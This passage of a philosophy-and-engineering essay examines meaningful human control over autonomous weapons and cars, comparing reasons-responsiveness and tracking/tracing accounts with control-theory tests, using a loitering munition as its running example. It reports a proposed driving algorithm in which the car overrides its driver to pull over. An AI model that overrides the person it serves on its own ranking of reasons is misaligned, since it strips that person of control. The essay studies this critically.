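The mechanism must be regularly receptive. This means that in some possible situations where the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent recognises a sufficient reason to act differently. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral. Todd and Tognazzini give the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for 50 dollars. If she would recognise that 5 million dollars was too much but not that 6 million was, something has gone wrong with her judgment, and being right about 5 million doesn't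 show that she is responsible for her purchase.

Reactivity need only be weak, meaning that in at least one possible situation the agent recognises a sufficient reason to act differently and does so for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza think that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to all of them, so one such situation is enough.

Alfred Mele objected with the case of Fred, an agoraphobe who hasn't left his house for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. Fred would have gone out if the house had been on fire, so he is weakly reactive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that he is therefore responsible for missing the wedding. His fear is strong but not irresistible, which distinguishes him from someone whose brain a manipulator is controlling. They add that being responsible is not the same as being blameworthy, and they wouldn't blame him.

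Weak reactivity may be tolerable in a theory of who is open to praise and blame, but it would be a poor standard for control over a weapon. An operator who would abort only if the munition dived at her own barracks would be weakly reactive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to want more. They require responses to strong reasons across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, and their example of someone whose mechanism is not responsive enough is an agoraphobe who can't bring himself to go into the street to help someone.

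In Todd and Tognazzini's own counterexample, which is about receptivity, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He recognises that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he inexplicably can't see your pain as such a reason. If his overall pattern of recognising reasons counts as understandable, the theory makes him responsible for slapping you, although he couldn't recognise the reason against it. If it doesn't, the theory also excuses him for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason. It doesn't help to assume that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise the rest, because Tony could be blind to a whole type. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that, to be responsible, an agent must at least be able to recognise the reason that is actually present.

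A munition's crew could have the same kind of gap. Suppose their training covers every sort of protected vehicle except armoured ambulances. They would do well in most tests, and their pattern of success would be understandable, but they couldn't recognise the reason to spare an armoured ambulance in front of them.

### Making the mechanism one's own

A hypnotist could in principle give someone a mechanism that responds to reasons very well. Fischer therefore adds that the mechanism must be the agent's own. It isn't her own if somebody has secretly taken over her mind, as in *The Manchurian Candidate*.

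An agent makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's summary, she must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her morally because of those effects, and her evidence must support both beliefs in an appropriate way. For example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the method is random and that others will hold her responsible for the result.

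Many philosophers dislike the idea that people's beliefs about themselves help determine whether they are responsible, because it might seem to let someone escape responsibility by refusing to accept it. Fischer says he could give up this idea if necessary and keep his main claims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply a version of it to weapons, where the worry is that a commander won't accept responsibility for a munition's mistakes.

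### Nozick's conditions for knowledge

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend responsiveness to reasons from people to weapons by treating the munition, its screens and its operators as a single decision-making mechanism. They draw on philosophers and cognitive scientists who think human decisions already depend on things outside the brain. They then restate responsiveness to reasons using an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge.

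Nozick wanted to know what a true belief needs in order to be knowledge. His theory first appeared in 1981, and Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, gives four conditions for a person S to know a proposition p:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

When the last two conditions hold of a true belief, Nozick says that the belief tracks the truth.

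In one of his examples for the third condition, a man named Henry drives past a barn and believes it is a barn. He is right, but he is unaware that the countryside is full of papier-mâché copies. If this one hadn't been a real barn, it might well have been a copy, and he would have believed the same thing. So he doesn't know it is a barn. Like Henry, an operator who happens to be looking at the only real armoured vehicle in a field of inflatable decoys doesn't know that it is real, even though her belief is true and she has good evidence for it.

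Nozick intends the fourth condition to cover similar situations as well as the actual one, where the first two conditions already require that p be true and that S believe it. In an example he takes from Gilbert Harman, newspapers correctly report that a dictator has been killed. Later all the media falsely deny it, and everyone who hears the denial stops believing the original story. One man misses the denial and still believes the dictator is dead. His true belief isn't knowledge, because he would have been misled too if he had heard the denial.

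Neither condition requires S to be right in every conceivable situation. Copies of barns in another country, for example, don't stop Henry from knowing. Barrington expresses this limit in terms of possible worlds. The third condition, which he calls sensitivity, concerns the closest worlds in which p is false, and the fourth, adherence, concerns nearby worlds in which p is true. Becker and Black trace forms of the sensitivity idea to Fred Dretske in 1971 and Alvin Goldman in 1976, and describe it as an ability to distinguish p from its absence.

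The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Nozick's theory as externalist. On an externalist theory, whether a person knows something can depend on facts about her connection to the world that she may be unaware of. A belief can track the truth even if the believer doesn't know how it does so. The idea of tracking is therefore easy to extend to machines, but tracking by itself doesn't require anyone to understand what is going on, which is one reason for having a second condition.

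### The tracking condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply Nozick's third and fourth conditions to the methods soldiers use to find things out. Suppose a soldier needs to know whether children are present at the target. The method is whatever the soldier relies on to find out, which for the munition includes the seeker, the camera, the screen and the operator's eyes. If there were no children, the method should not indicate any, and if there were children, it should indicate them. The method may be probabilistic, as most machine learning is, but then somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for the purpose.

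The system must also act on people's moral reasons. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, not children, and could in principle be lawful targets. The reasons of the people in charge may then change, and the system has to change its behaviour accordingly.

A commander's reasons for an attack can change even when nothing in the search area looks different. Suppose a ceasefire begins ten minutes after the munition is launched. The commander no longer has good reason to destroy vehicles there. If her order to stand down can't reach the munition, the system has stopped tracking her reasons, although its sensor data on the area may still be excellent.

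Under the full condition, a decision-making system must be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between people and the final effects. Someone must also be able to demonstrate and verify that it is.

### If there were children beside the vehicle

Applying the tracking condition to the loitering munition means asking whether the whole system would behave differently if children were standing beside the armoured vehicle and, if so, whose reasons would explain the difference.

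Suppose the manufacturer trained the seeker only on vehicles, so it doesn't respond to people. The operator sees two children on the video, knows her orders allow her to abort to spare them, and does so. The system has responded to her reasons and to those of the people who wrote her orders. Now suppose her screen shows only an outline of the vehicle and a confidence score. She can't see the children, so the dive continues. The system fails the test, even if the seeker is very good at finding armoured vehicles.

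A weapon system can also respond to human reasons without any input from its operator. Suppose the designers, following a rule made by the legislature, have added a detector that breaks off the attack whenever unarmed people are within 30 metres. The munition would turn away because of the designers' and legislators' reasons, even if the operator were asleep. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow this, since they require only that the reasons be some human's, not necessarily the operator's.

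Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow people to keep control by changing a system's surroundings. If self-driving cars weren't good enough at avoiding cyclists, a city could give the cars separate lanes. Similarly, a commander could place the munition's search area over an evacuated training ground. She would have put it somewhere else if families had still been living there, so her choice of area tracks a relevant reason. The munition itself still wouldn't respond to a child who wandered in, and how much this matters depends on how easily that could happen.

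A munition might also spare the children by accident, in which case nobody's moral reasons explain what it does. Suppose warm bodies beside a vehicle blur its outline in the thermal image, and the seeker's confidence score falls too low for an attack. The munition would pass a test with heated, child-sized dummies. But the same blurring would make it turn away from a tank surrounded by sheep, and on a hot afternoon, when bodies are no warmer than the ground, it might attack a vehicle surrounded by children.

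### Huskies and wolves

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a simpler system with the same problem, taken from work by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues. A machine-learning system learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and it classified new pictures correctly. But most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background and the husky photographs didn't, so the system had learned to detect snow. It would classify a husky in the snow as a wolf.

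The classifier's output is accurate, but it doesn't track the difference between wolves and huskies. To do so, it would have to classify a wolf as a wolf and a husky as something else in many settings, whether the background is snow or green vegetation. It does this only when the background happens to match the animal.

A seeker could score highly in the same way. Suppose all the armoured vehicles in its training images had just been driven, and all the civilian vehicles had been parked overnight. The seeker might learn to detect hot engines. It would then do very well on test images from the same collection, but on a real road it would attack a bus that had just stopped.

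An engineer would reasonably answer that this calls for better tests, such as pictures of huskies in the snow and buses with hot engines. Once someone suspects that the background affects the result, a test can show whether it does. So the part of tracking that concerns facts is fairly close to ordinary engineering. The difficulty is thinking to test for snow before the system encounters a husky in it. Someone must also decide beforehand which differences the system should respond to. That decision is easy for the photographs, since the task is to identify the animal, but for the munition it is a moral question. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who accept the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a particular system meets it, because they disagree about which reasons are relevant.

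### The tracing condition

A system could respond to the right reasons without anyone understanding how it worked or accepting that they had to answer for it. The tracing condition is meant to exclude this. It requires at least one person, somewhere in the system's design or use, who meets both of the following requirements:

- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
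- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to her because of those effects and her own role.

The same person has to both know the system and answer for it, so it isn't enough to have a programmer who knows it and a commander who answers for it.

The word "tracing" comes from cases such as that of a drunk driver. He may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink, knowing that he would drive. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

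With complex machines, responsibility often has to be traced through several people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the collision avoidance systems in airliners, which pilots normally defer to in a split-second emergency. Before relying on such a system, a pilot should check that it will let him do what he ought to do, or have someone check it for him. If he could have checked but didn't, and later finds that he can't prevent a collision, he may be responsible because of that earlier failure. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he did everything he should have and one of them failed in their duties, that person may be responsible. The designers have a duty not to make the system so obscure that users can't check it.

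The munition's operator has a similar duty. Before her shift she should find out, for example, whether the abort button still works during the final dive. If the manufacturer treats this as a trade secret, it makes her duty impossible to fulfil.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that military commanders can currently meet either requirement. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how much supervision it needs, whether anyone can deactivate it at once, whether an enemy could take over its software, and how well its operators are trained. Officially requiring a general to weigh all this doesn't ensure that she can. People who depend heavily on computers may also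 feel less responsible for the results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore see training as part of a weapon's design. They want someone to be able and motivated to prevent a bad outcome, as well as someone to blame if it happens.

They consider both conditions necessary. A system that fails the tracking condition is like a person acting under a phobia or a powerful drug, because human minds cause its behavior but don't rationally control it. A system that fails the tracing condition is more like a brainwashed person, who responds to somebody's reasons but not to her own.

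Unlike O'Connell, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't always require a human decision shortly before each attack, but they doubt that NATO's existing procedures will always be enough. In 2018 they judged that robots of the time couldn't track the relevant reasons in unstructured surroundings, and that letting them start attacks there unsupervised would not be meaningful human control. They left open whether future weapons could do better in the right kind of operation.

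### Veluwenkamp on which reasons count

Herman Veluwenkamp (2022) thinks the tracking condition is ambiguous. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* distinguishes motivating reasons from normative ones. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts, and on a standard account it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an action, and most philosophers take it to be a fact. For example, Alida brings an umbrella because she thinks it will rain and she doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to bring it but no normative reason.

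The difference is much more serious for the munition. Suppose the operator wants to destroy a troop carrier and believes she has found one, but the vehicle is an ambulance. A system that tracks her motivating reasons will help her destroy it, while one that tracks normative reasons won't, because the fact that the vehicle is an ambulance is a reason not to attack.

According to Veluwenkamp, people who have tried to turn the account into design guidance have usually chosen motivating reasons or something like them. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, for example, arranged drivers' reasons on a scale from the immediate, such as an intention to steer right, to the more distant, such as a plan to get home. Veluwenkamp finds the scale useful but thinks intentions and plans don't belong on it, because a driver can intend something she has no good reason to do.

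His argument for normative reasons comes from the theory of responsibility. A drug addict with irresistible cravings acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes taking it will satisfy her. But she lacks the ability to respond to good reasons to stop. If meaningful human control is plausible because of this theory, it should concern normative reasons too.

Tracking moral reasons may also fail to show who is responsible. Defenders of the account sometimes use tracking for this purpose, on the basis that the people whose reasons a system follows are the people in control of it. But many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that moral reasons are agent-neutral, meaning they are the same for everyone. If the children's safety is a reason for the operator to call off the attack, it is equally a reason for the designer and the commander, so the munition's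 response to it doesn't show which of them is in control.

Veluwenkamp considers three solutions. One could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but the account would then conflict with many moral theories. One could return to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, but the account would then lose the support of the theory of responsibility. He prefers to stop using tracking to decide who is responsible. The system would have to respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, and the tracing condition alone would determine who answers for the outcome.

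This repair is sensible, but it changes the original idea more than it may seem to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a weapon can satisfy the tracking condition by following the bad reasons of a commander who knowingly breaks the law, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement to follow good ones. The repair also makes the second question about the children less important, since "because of whose reasons?" no longer identifies the responsible person. Suppose a munition identified an ambulance and did not carry out the operator's mistaken order to attack it. It would track better on Veluwenkamp's version than one that carried out the order. Whether it was under human control would depend on whether somebody understood that it would not carry out such orders and accepted responsibility for this.

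### Reasons, owners and understanding

Kalman's rank test for controllability is closer to regulative control than to guidance control, because it concerns what could be done rather than why something was done.

Engineering control and moral control can each exist without the other. Suppose a commander fires a missile that nobody can steer or recall. Once it is in flight, the matrix B contains only zeros and the controllability matrix has rank 0. But she may have responded to the right reason by watching the road for an hour and waiting for a school bus to leave, and she wouldn't have fired if it had stayed. The loitering munition has full rank in the sideways-motion model, but if its operator has orders never to abort, the children beside the vehicle make no difference to whether it strikes.

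Adding the children to the model doesn't solve this. Suppose an engineer adds the number of children near the aim point to the munition's state as a third variable, and assumes that it stays constant during the dive. The fins can't change this number, so the controllability matrix has rank 2 where it now needs 3, and the munition fails the controllability test. But people want the munition to change course because of the children, not to change how many are there. The rank test for observability is more useful here, since it shows whether the number can be determined from the sensor readings. Neither test establishes that the number of children should affect the attack, while the number of sheep perhaps should not.

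The tests also don't depend on who supplies the inputs. If an enemy takes over the munition's controls, A, B and C and the ranks stay the same. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the people who launched it would have completely lost control.

Finally, a system can be controllable even if nobody knows it. The test shows that suitable inputs exist, but not that anyone could find them in time or would understand their effects. An engineer who calculates the rank learns something about the munition's capabilities, which is part of the understanding that tracing requires. To meet the full condition, she must also know what the munition might do to the people below, and realise that they or their families could reasonably hold her to account for it.

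## Whether moral control is a kind of feedback control

The gap between the rank tests and guidance control doesn't settle whether moral control differs from engineering control in kind or only in degree. A thermostat and an airliner's autopilot also differ greatly, yet both measure an error and act to reduce it. If the difference is only one of degree, engineers could achieve moral control by adding sensors, state variables and outer loops, and a long enough test report could cover it. A test report of any length would be incomplete if the difference is one of kind.

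### Dennett's definition

The philosopher Daniel Dennett came close to the engineers' notion in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will. On his definition, A controls B when A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants it to be in. A homeowner controls her heating, for example, if she can get the room to any temperature she wants between 10 and 25°C. The definition is easy to compare with Kalman's:

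Kalman: for any two states x and x′, some admissible input takes the system from x to x′ in finite time.

Dennett: for any state s in B's normal range, if A wants B to be in s, A can bring B to s.

Both definitions concern what could happen, regardless of what does. Dennett narrows Kalman's "any state" to the normal range, which is sensible, since a driver can control a car without being able to make it fly. He also includes a controller, which Kalman's definition lacks. This is why an enemy can take over the munition without changing its ranks. Dennett's A must be able to drive the system into the states A wants, and must have wants or something like them, so by his definition an enemy who has taken over the munition controls it.

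Control in this sense comes in degrees. Suppose the munition's normal states are searching, target found, diving and aborted. An operator whose only option is to abort can bring about one of these four states, so her control is partial. She would have more control if she could also send the munition back to searching.

All this favours the view that moral control is a kind of feedback control, because Dennett was looking for the sort of control that makes free will worth having. But an operator who wants to hit ambulances and can do so whenever she likes has excellent control by his definition. Fischer and Ravizza would also ask whether good reasons could change what she wants. Dennett's definition can't cover this by being applied twice, with the reasons controlling the operator and the operator controlling the munition, because his controller must have wants and reasons don't have any.

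### Thermometers and reasons

Tracking looks more like something an engineer could build. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), including van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp, compare it to a thermometer. A system's behaviour should vary with the reasons of the relevant people, as a column of mercury varies with the temperature of a room. If the air becomes more humid but no warmer, the mercury should stay where it is. Similarly, someone who only ever changes jobs for higher pay is tracking money, not necessarily how rewarding the work is.

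A thermometer measures temperature but doesn't control it, so a better engineering comparison is a thermostat whose owner keeps turning the dial, making the room's temperature follow a changing reference value. If people's reasons could replace the dial setting, what philosophers call tracking would be the engineers' kind with an unusual reference signal.

The comparison with feedback control fits what Veluwenkamp calls motivating reasons better than normative ones. An operator's beliefs and desires are mental states, and a system could in principle vary with them as mercury varies with heat, even when she is mistaken. A normative reason, such as the fact that a vehicle is an ambulance, isn't a state of anyone's mind. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) agrees with Veluwenkamp that systems should track normative reasons, and repeats his warning that these may belong to nobody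 in particular. A feedback loop works the same way whatever the source of its reference signal, so this wouldn't stop an engineer from building one, but she would still need someone to tell her which facts the signal should include.

### Reasons in order of distance

A group of philosophers and engineers, most of them at Delft University of Technology, have tried to build the philosophers' conditions into engineering models, mainly for cars. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) start from John Michon's 1985 division of driving into strategic planning (where to go), tactical manoeuvres (such as overtaking) and operational control (steering and braking). They take this to be typical of how engineers think about control. On this view, a person controls a car to the extent that it responds to her plans, manoeuvres or operations.

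They find this sense of control too easy to satisfy. Software can control a car in this sense just as a person can, but only a person can be held responsible for a crash. Someone who has only told the car where to go also counts as controlling it, even if she doesn't understand the processes that get it there.

They therefore use work by philosophers of action to extend Michon's layers into the scale of reasons that Veluwenkamp discusses. They call the immediate reasons "proximal" and the more distant ones "distal", and put traffic law and a society's values at the distal end. Distal reasons usually come earlier and are more complex, and they affect the car only through more proximal ones. Only the order matters, so if someone on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, her reason is still proximal even though the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later.

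Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry. The car responded well enough to the driver's proximal reasons, and would have slowed down if he had braked, but it didn't respond to his more distal intention to arrive safely. It couldn't recognise the lorry or detect that he wasn't ready to intervene, so it didn't stop by itself. They conclude that more automation can increase meaningful human control if it makes a car respond to more of the relevant human reasons.

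For a future car they suggest an algorithm with two rules:

1. The car sets aside any reason that clashes with a more distal one.
2. Of the reasons that remain, it acts on the most proximal.

In one of their invented examples, John is going home on autopilot when his car reaches an accident. He doesn't feel like stopping, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car overrides him, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

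Control engineers would recognise this arrangement, in which an outer layer limits the inner ones, much as in Leveson's hierarchy. On the munition, the law protecting ambulances would override an operator who wanted to continue a dive. But a more distal reason isn't always better. Suppose the army has a standing order never to abort, and the operator wants to abort because she sees children. Her reason is more proximal than the order, so under rule 1 the order overrides it. The children are safe only if the designers have included a law that forbids the attack and ranked it above the order.

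Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that other algorithms are possible and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track. Their evidence is one real crash and two stories, with no measurements. Rule 1 also requires a way to detect conflicts between reasons, and they leave that detection to future technology or to people elsewhere in the system.

Later work has tried to add numbers. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a case study of Tesla users, mentions a quantitative formulation for vehicle control that draws on the scale. It also gives the example of a driver who wants to change lanes smoothly, so the car should do so in a way she finds smooth. The example is convenient because engineers already measure smoothness, whereas they have no similar measure for most moral reasons.

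In 2020 Simeon Calvert and Mecacci published a control-system description of automated driving in mixed city traffic. Calvert (2025) explains in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that the description combines the scale with a detailed classification of what tracking and tracing involve, and is meant as a basis for later measurement. He also describes a model that scores tracing by estimating how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control over it, but he reports no such score for tracking.

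### The four properties

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues wanted properties that designers could work towards in any field. They list four:

- The system has an explicitly defined range of situations in which it may operate, with moral as well as technical limits, and the machine stays within it.
- The people and the machine have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and one another's abilities.
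- The people responsible have enough ability and authority to control the system.
- Each action of the machine has an explicit link to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

They illustrate the properties with an automated car and with software that scores job applicants' video interviews, but they measure nothing in either case. The property about ability and authority comes with something like a formula, based on work by Frank Flemisch and colleagues:

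responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Under this rule, nobody should hold the munition's operator responsible for failing to abort when a jammer has cut her link, whatever authority her orders give her. Similarly, a driver who has stopped paying attention may have final authority over the car but little ability to use it.

Two of Leveson's conditions for control, having a model of the process and being able to act on it, reappear in a new form in the account by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. Their larger addition is moral limits. Carmakers already define the conditions a driving system can handle, such as types of road and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers also to define what the system ought to do. They give the example of a hammer, which can injure a person but shouldn't be used that way.

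They think the moral limits are probably the hardest to enforce. The morally relevant elements can't be quantified and people disagree about them, so the boundary is blurred and there is no yes-or-no test for whether a machine has stayed inside it. They want people, not the machine, to decide when the system should go outside that boundary. They thereby concede much to those who think moral control differs in kind from feedback control.

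### An experiment with drivers

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, turned three of the four properties into questions for people in a driving simulator. They left out the fourth, the limits on where the system may operate, because these were the same throughout.

The 24 drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. The car kept to 50 km/h, so they could only steer. In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit him if the driver hadn't intervened. In half of these runs, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together. In the other half, the automation gave way when the driver applied enough force, and resumed about a second after the driver stopped applying it. After each run, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 things such as how far they felt they had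 sufficient control, how well the car understood their intentions and how responsible they felt.

George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the drivers' measured behaviour, but confirmed only one. Drivers felt less understood when they and the automation pushed against each other on the wheel (p = 0.001). Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, which was also statistically significant (p = 0.014) but the opposite of what they had predicted. With 15 tests, results as strong as the second turn up by chance fairly often, so the first is more trustworthy.

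The car followed a pre-recorded path, and its controller had fixed settings that didn't adapt to the driver. A controller that didn't resist the driver's steering was apparently enough to make people feel that the car understood them. So a high rating can't show that a car tracks its driver's reasons, because an engineer can raise the rating by adjusting the steering forces.

George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary because all the drivers were aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community at Delft. When the driver and the automation steered together, drivers reacted sooner to the failure and passed the motorcyclist with more time to spare. An engineer would value that result even if the drivers' ratings had not differed.

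Testing the machine's own decisions comes closer to measuring tracking than asking people how they feel. *CARE Drive* (2026) proposes a way to test whether the driving decisions of vision-language models, which are AI systems that process both images and text, respond systematically to explicit human reasons. However, a system could pass when someone has stated the reasons for it and still miss them on the road.

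### Society as the outer loop

Calvert tries to extend the approach to every autonomous system. He derives nine principles from work on weapons, driving and healthcare. They include backup safeguards, clear roles for people and machines, and the involvement of everyone with a stake in the system. He then arranges the people concerned around the machine, with its user at the centre, designers and trainers further out, and regulators, government and society beyond them.

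Much of moral control is feedback. The user learns from experience, and the machine may too. If the results upset people, society puts pressure on the government, regulators and designers, who change the rules, the training or the software. Suppose a munition destroys an ambulance. Newspapers report it, an inquiry follows, and the manufacturer updates the seeker some months later, so the feedback corrects the error only after it has killed people.

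The inquiry might also conclude that the munition met its specification but that the specification was wrong. A thermostat can't detect that its 20°C target is wrong. An engineer could add another controller to choose that target, but the new controller would need its own target. People on an inquiry can argue about what the target should have been, and change their minds as they do.

Calvert describes how a hospital might apply his framework to AI diagnosis, but he doesn't test it. He acknowledges that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, because people must define and validate the relevant reasons for each system, but he thinks the framework will make this easy in practice. The driving experiment gives some reason to doubt that, since even experienced researchers couldn't predict most of the links between what drivers did and how much control they felt they had.

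### Answering to other people

People also have to explain themselves at an inquiry. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, argues that people and machines differ in kind in this respect.

Battaglia relies partly on the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who thinks that moral obligations are essentially between people. If I have an obligation to you, you have the standing to demand that I meet it and to ask for my reasons if I don't. She also draws on Robert Brandom, who holds that anyone who makes a claim takes on a commitment that others may challenge and that the speaker must be able to defend. She finds a similar idea in Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own. On her reading, a person makes the mechanism her own partly by joining a community whose members hold one another to account.

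A machine takes inputs and produces outputs, but it doesn't recognise anyone as entitled to an explanation. Battaglia concludes that machines can't be responsible, and that people must keep ultimate authority over life-and-death decisions, however advanced machines become.

Suppose the operator lets the munition dive at an ambulance. An engineer can treat the strike as an error and use it to adjust the seeker. The driver's family can ask the operator why she didn't abort. She might say that the red cross wasn't visible on her screen, or admit that she had stopped looking. Unlike a controller receiving an error signal, she has to answer to the family. They can accept or reject her excuse, and if they reject it, she owes them something more.

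One objection is that chatbots now give reasons for their answers and revise those answers when someone objects. Battaglia would call this a simulation, since the chatbot doesn't commit itself to anything. But on Brandom's account, whether someone has a commitment depends partly on how others treat her. If people began treating machines as committed to what they say, Battaglia would need to explain why that wasn't enough for the machines to have commitments.

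A more serious difficulty is that the decision-making mechanism Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe includes people, who can be answerable for what happens. They never proposed that the munition itself should answer to anyone. They also start from the principle that people should remain in control and responsible, which is close to Battaglia's conclusion. Her argument works against someone who wants to give machines moral authority, but it doesn't refute an account in which the mechanism consists of both the human and the machine.

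Battaglia's argument about answering to others makes it hard to believe that answerability is a kind of feedback. This affects the tracing condition, which requires someone who understands that others may hold her to account. It affects the tracking condition much less, because an engineer could accept the whole argument and still think that tracking is an unusually demanding form of feedback control.

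Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing "control" with "command". They think "control" implies micromanaging machines that have little autonomy, whereas a commander can state her intent and let subordinates work out how to achieve it. But a commander can normally ask a human subordinate to justify how he used that freedom, so changing the word doesn't avoid Battaglia's problem.

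### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raise a different objection in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argue that even if a machine always did what a good soldier would do, it wouldn't do so for the right reasons, because it doesn't act for reasons at all. On one common theory, acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire, and on another it requires taking some fact to count in favour of the action. They think machines can't meet either requirement.

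To show why this matters, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopath who doesn't see harm to other people as a reason against anything, but who would fight lawfully in a just war. Many people would still feel uneasy about sending him if the army could send someone with a conscience. The three treat the resemblance as a moral reason against using autonomous weapons, though other considerations might outweigh it.

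The obvious reply is again that the mechanism includes people. A soldier can fire a rifle for a good reason even though the rifle has no reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio similarly answer the worry that machines can't recognise reasons by saying that the people in a system can supply its responsiveness to reasons, or that designers can build it in. When the operator sees the children and aborts, the operator has acted for the right reason.

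The reply is sound, but it depends on the operator affecting what the system does. When her screen shows only an outline of the vehicle, her conscience doesn't improve the system's conduct, just as a kind officer doesn't improve the sociopath's conduct if he can't hear her orders. One way to check whether she has an effect is to compare what the system does with and without her in cases where the moral reasons differ.

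It is harder to say what the reply achieves when designers have built the responsiveness in. The legislators behind the munition's detector for unarmed people had a good reason, but it concerned such people in general, and nobody responded to the particular child beside the vehicle. This seems harmless when the machine spares someone. If a town council fences off a cliff and the fence stops a child, nobody objects that the council made no decision about that particular child.

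It seems worse when the machine kills. If the munition dives at a vehicle while the operator is asleep, the commander had a reason to destroy armoured vehicles in the area, but nobody considered whether to kill the people inside this one. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could say that this is what worries them. Defenders of tracking could answer that artillery crews often fire at coordinates without seeing who is there, so the objection would also condemn a lot of ordinary warfare. Some people would accept that conclusion. The dispute is about whether each killing needs its own reason, and testing the munition can't settle that.

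### Soldiers as parts of a system

The reply also assumes that people inside such a system can still act as moral agents. The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts this. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Artificial Intelligence, and the Problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2021), she argues that cybernetic thinking, which treats both people and machines as parts that process information, weakens soldiers' moral agency. If she is right, adding a human to the mechanism won't necessarily add the moral agency that the machine lacks, because the system also changes the human.

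This claim is partly psychological, so evidence should be relevant to it. George and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people tended to feel less like the cause of an action as automation increased. People who feel that they didn't cause an action are less likely to accept moral responsibility for it. In George and colleagues' own experiment, one driver felt less responsible when not actively steering, and another when the automation forced the wheel. But some drivers felt more responsible because they didn't trust the automation.

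These results come from short sessions with volunteers in a simulator, and soldiers who work with a weapon for months may react differently. If anything, the results suggest that the effect depends on the design. If so, engineers could try to reduce it, perhaps by giving operators more to do or by reminding them that the seeker makes mistakes.

Schwarz's concern extends beyond the design of a control panel, because cybernetic thinking also affects what engineers regard as an improvement. Suppose the operator hesitates for two seconds before she lets a dive continue. In a model of the loop, those two seconds are a delay, and delay usually makes feedback control worse, so an engineer would try to shorten it. But the operator may be using the time to decide whether the people in the vehicle should die. The engineer could instead specify a minimum pause, but the reason for it wouldn't come from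 control theory.

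## Whether the morally relevant facts can be observed

An operator who takes two extra seconds to decide whether the people in a vehicle should die needs to know who they are. The engineers' notion of observability and the philosophers' knowledge condition both concern whether she can know this. Even if everyone agrees on which facts matter, such as whether a vehicle is hostile, the operator may have no way to find them out.

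### When two situations have the same outputs

Imagine a parked truck below the munition. In one situation it carries ammunition and in the other it carries flour, but the munition's sensors and radio produce the same outputs in both, whatever anyone does. A feedback rule chooses each input from the outputs and inputs so far. At the first step the outputs are the same, so the rule chooses the same input. The outputs at the second step are then the same too, so it again chooses the same input, and so on. The munition dives at both trucks or at neither. (A rule that tosses a coin doesn't avoid this, because the chance of a dive is the same for both trucks.)

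The argument applies to any rule, and to people as well as software. An operator who has only the video also bases her choice on the system's outputs, and her conscience cannot help her spare a truck carrying flour and attack one carrying ammunition. If a patrol on the ground radios her to say what is in the truck, the system gains an output and she can treat the two cases differently. A system therefore cannot meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition for a fact that does not affect any of its outputs.

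Someone still has to decide whether the munition should attack all the trucks that nobody can tell apart or spare them all. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either policy.

### A vehicle's hostile status

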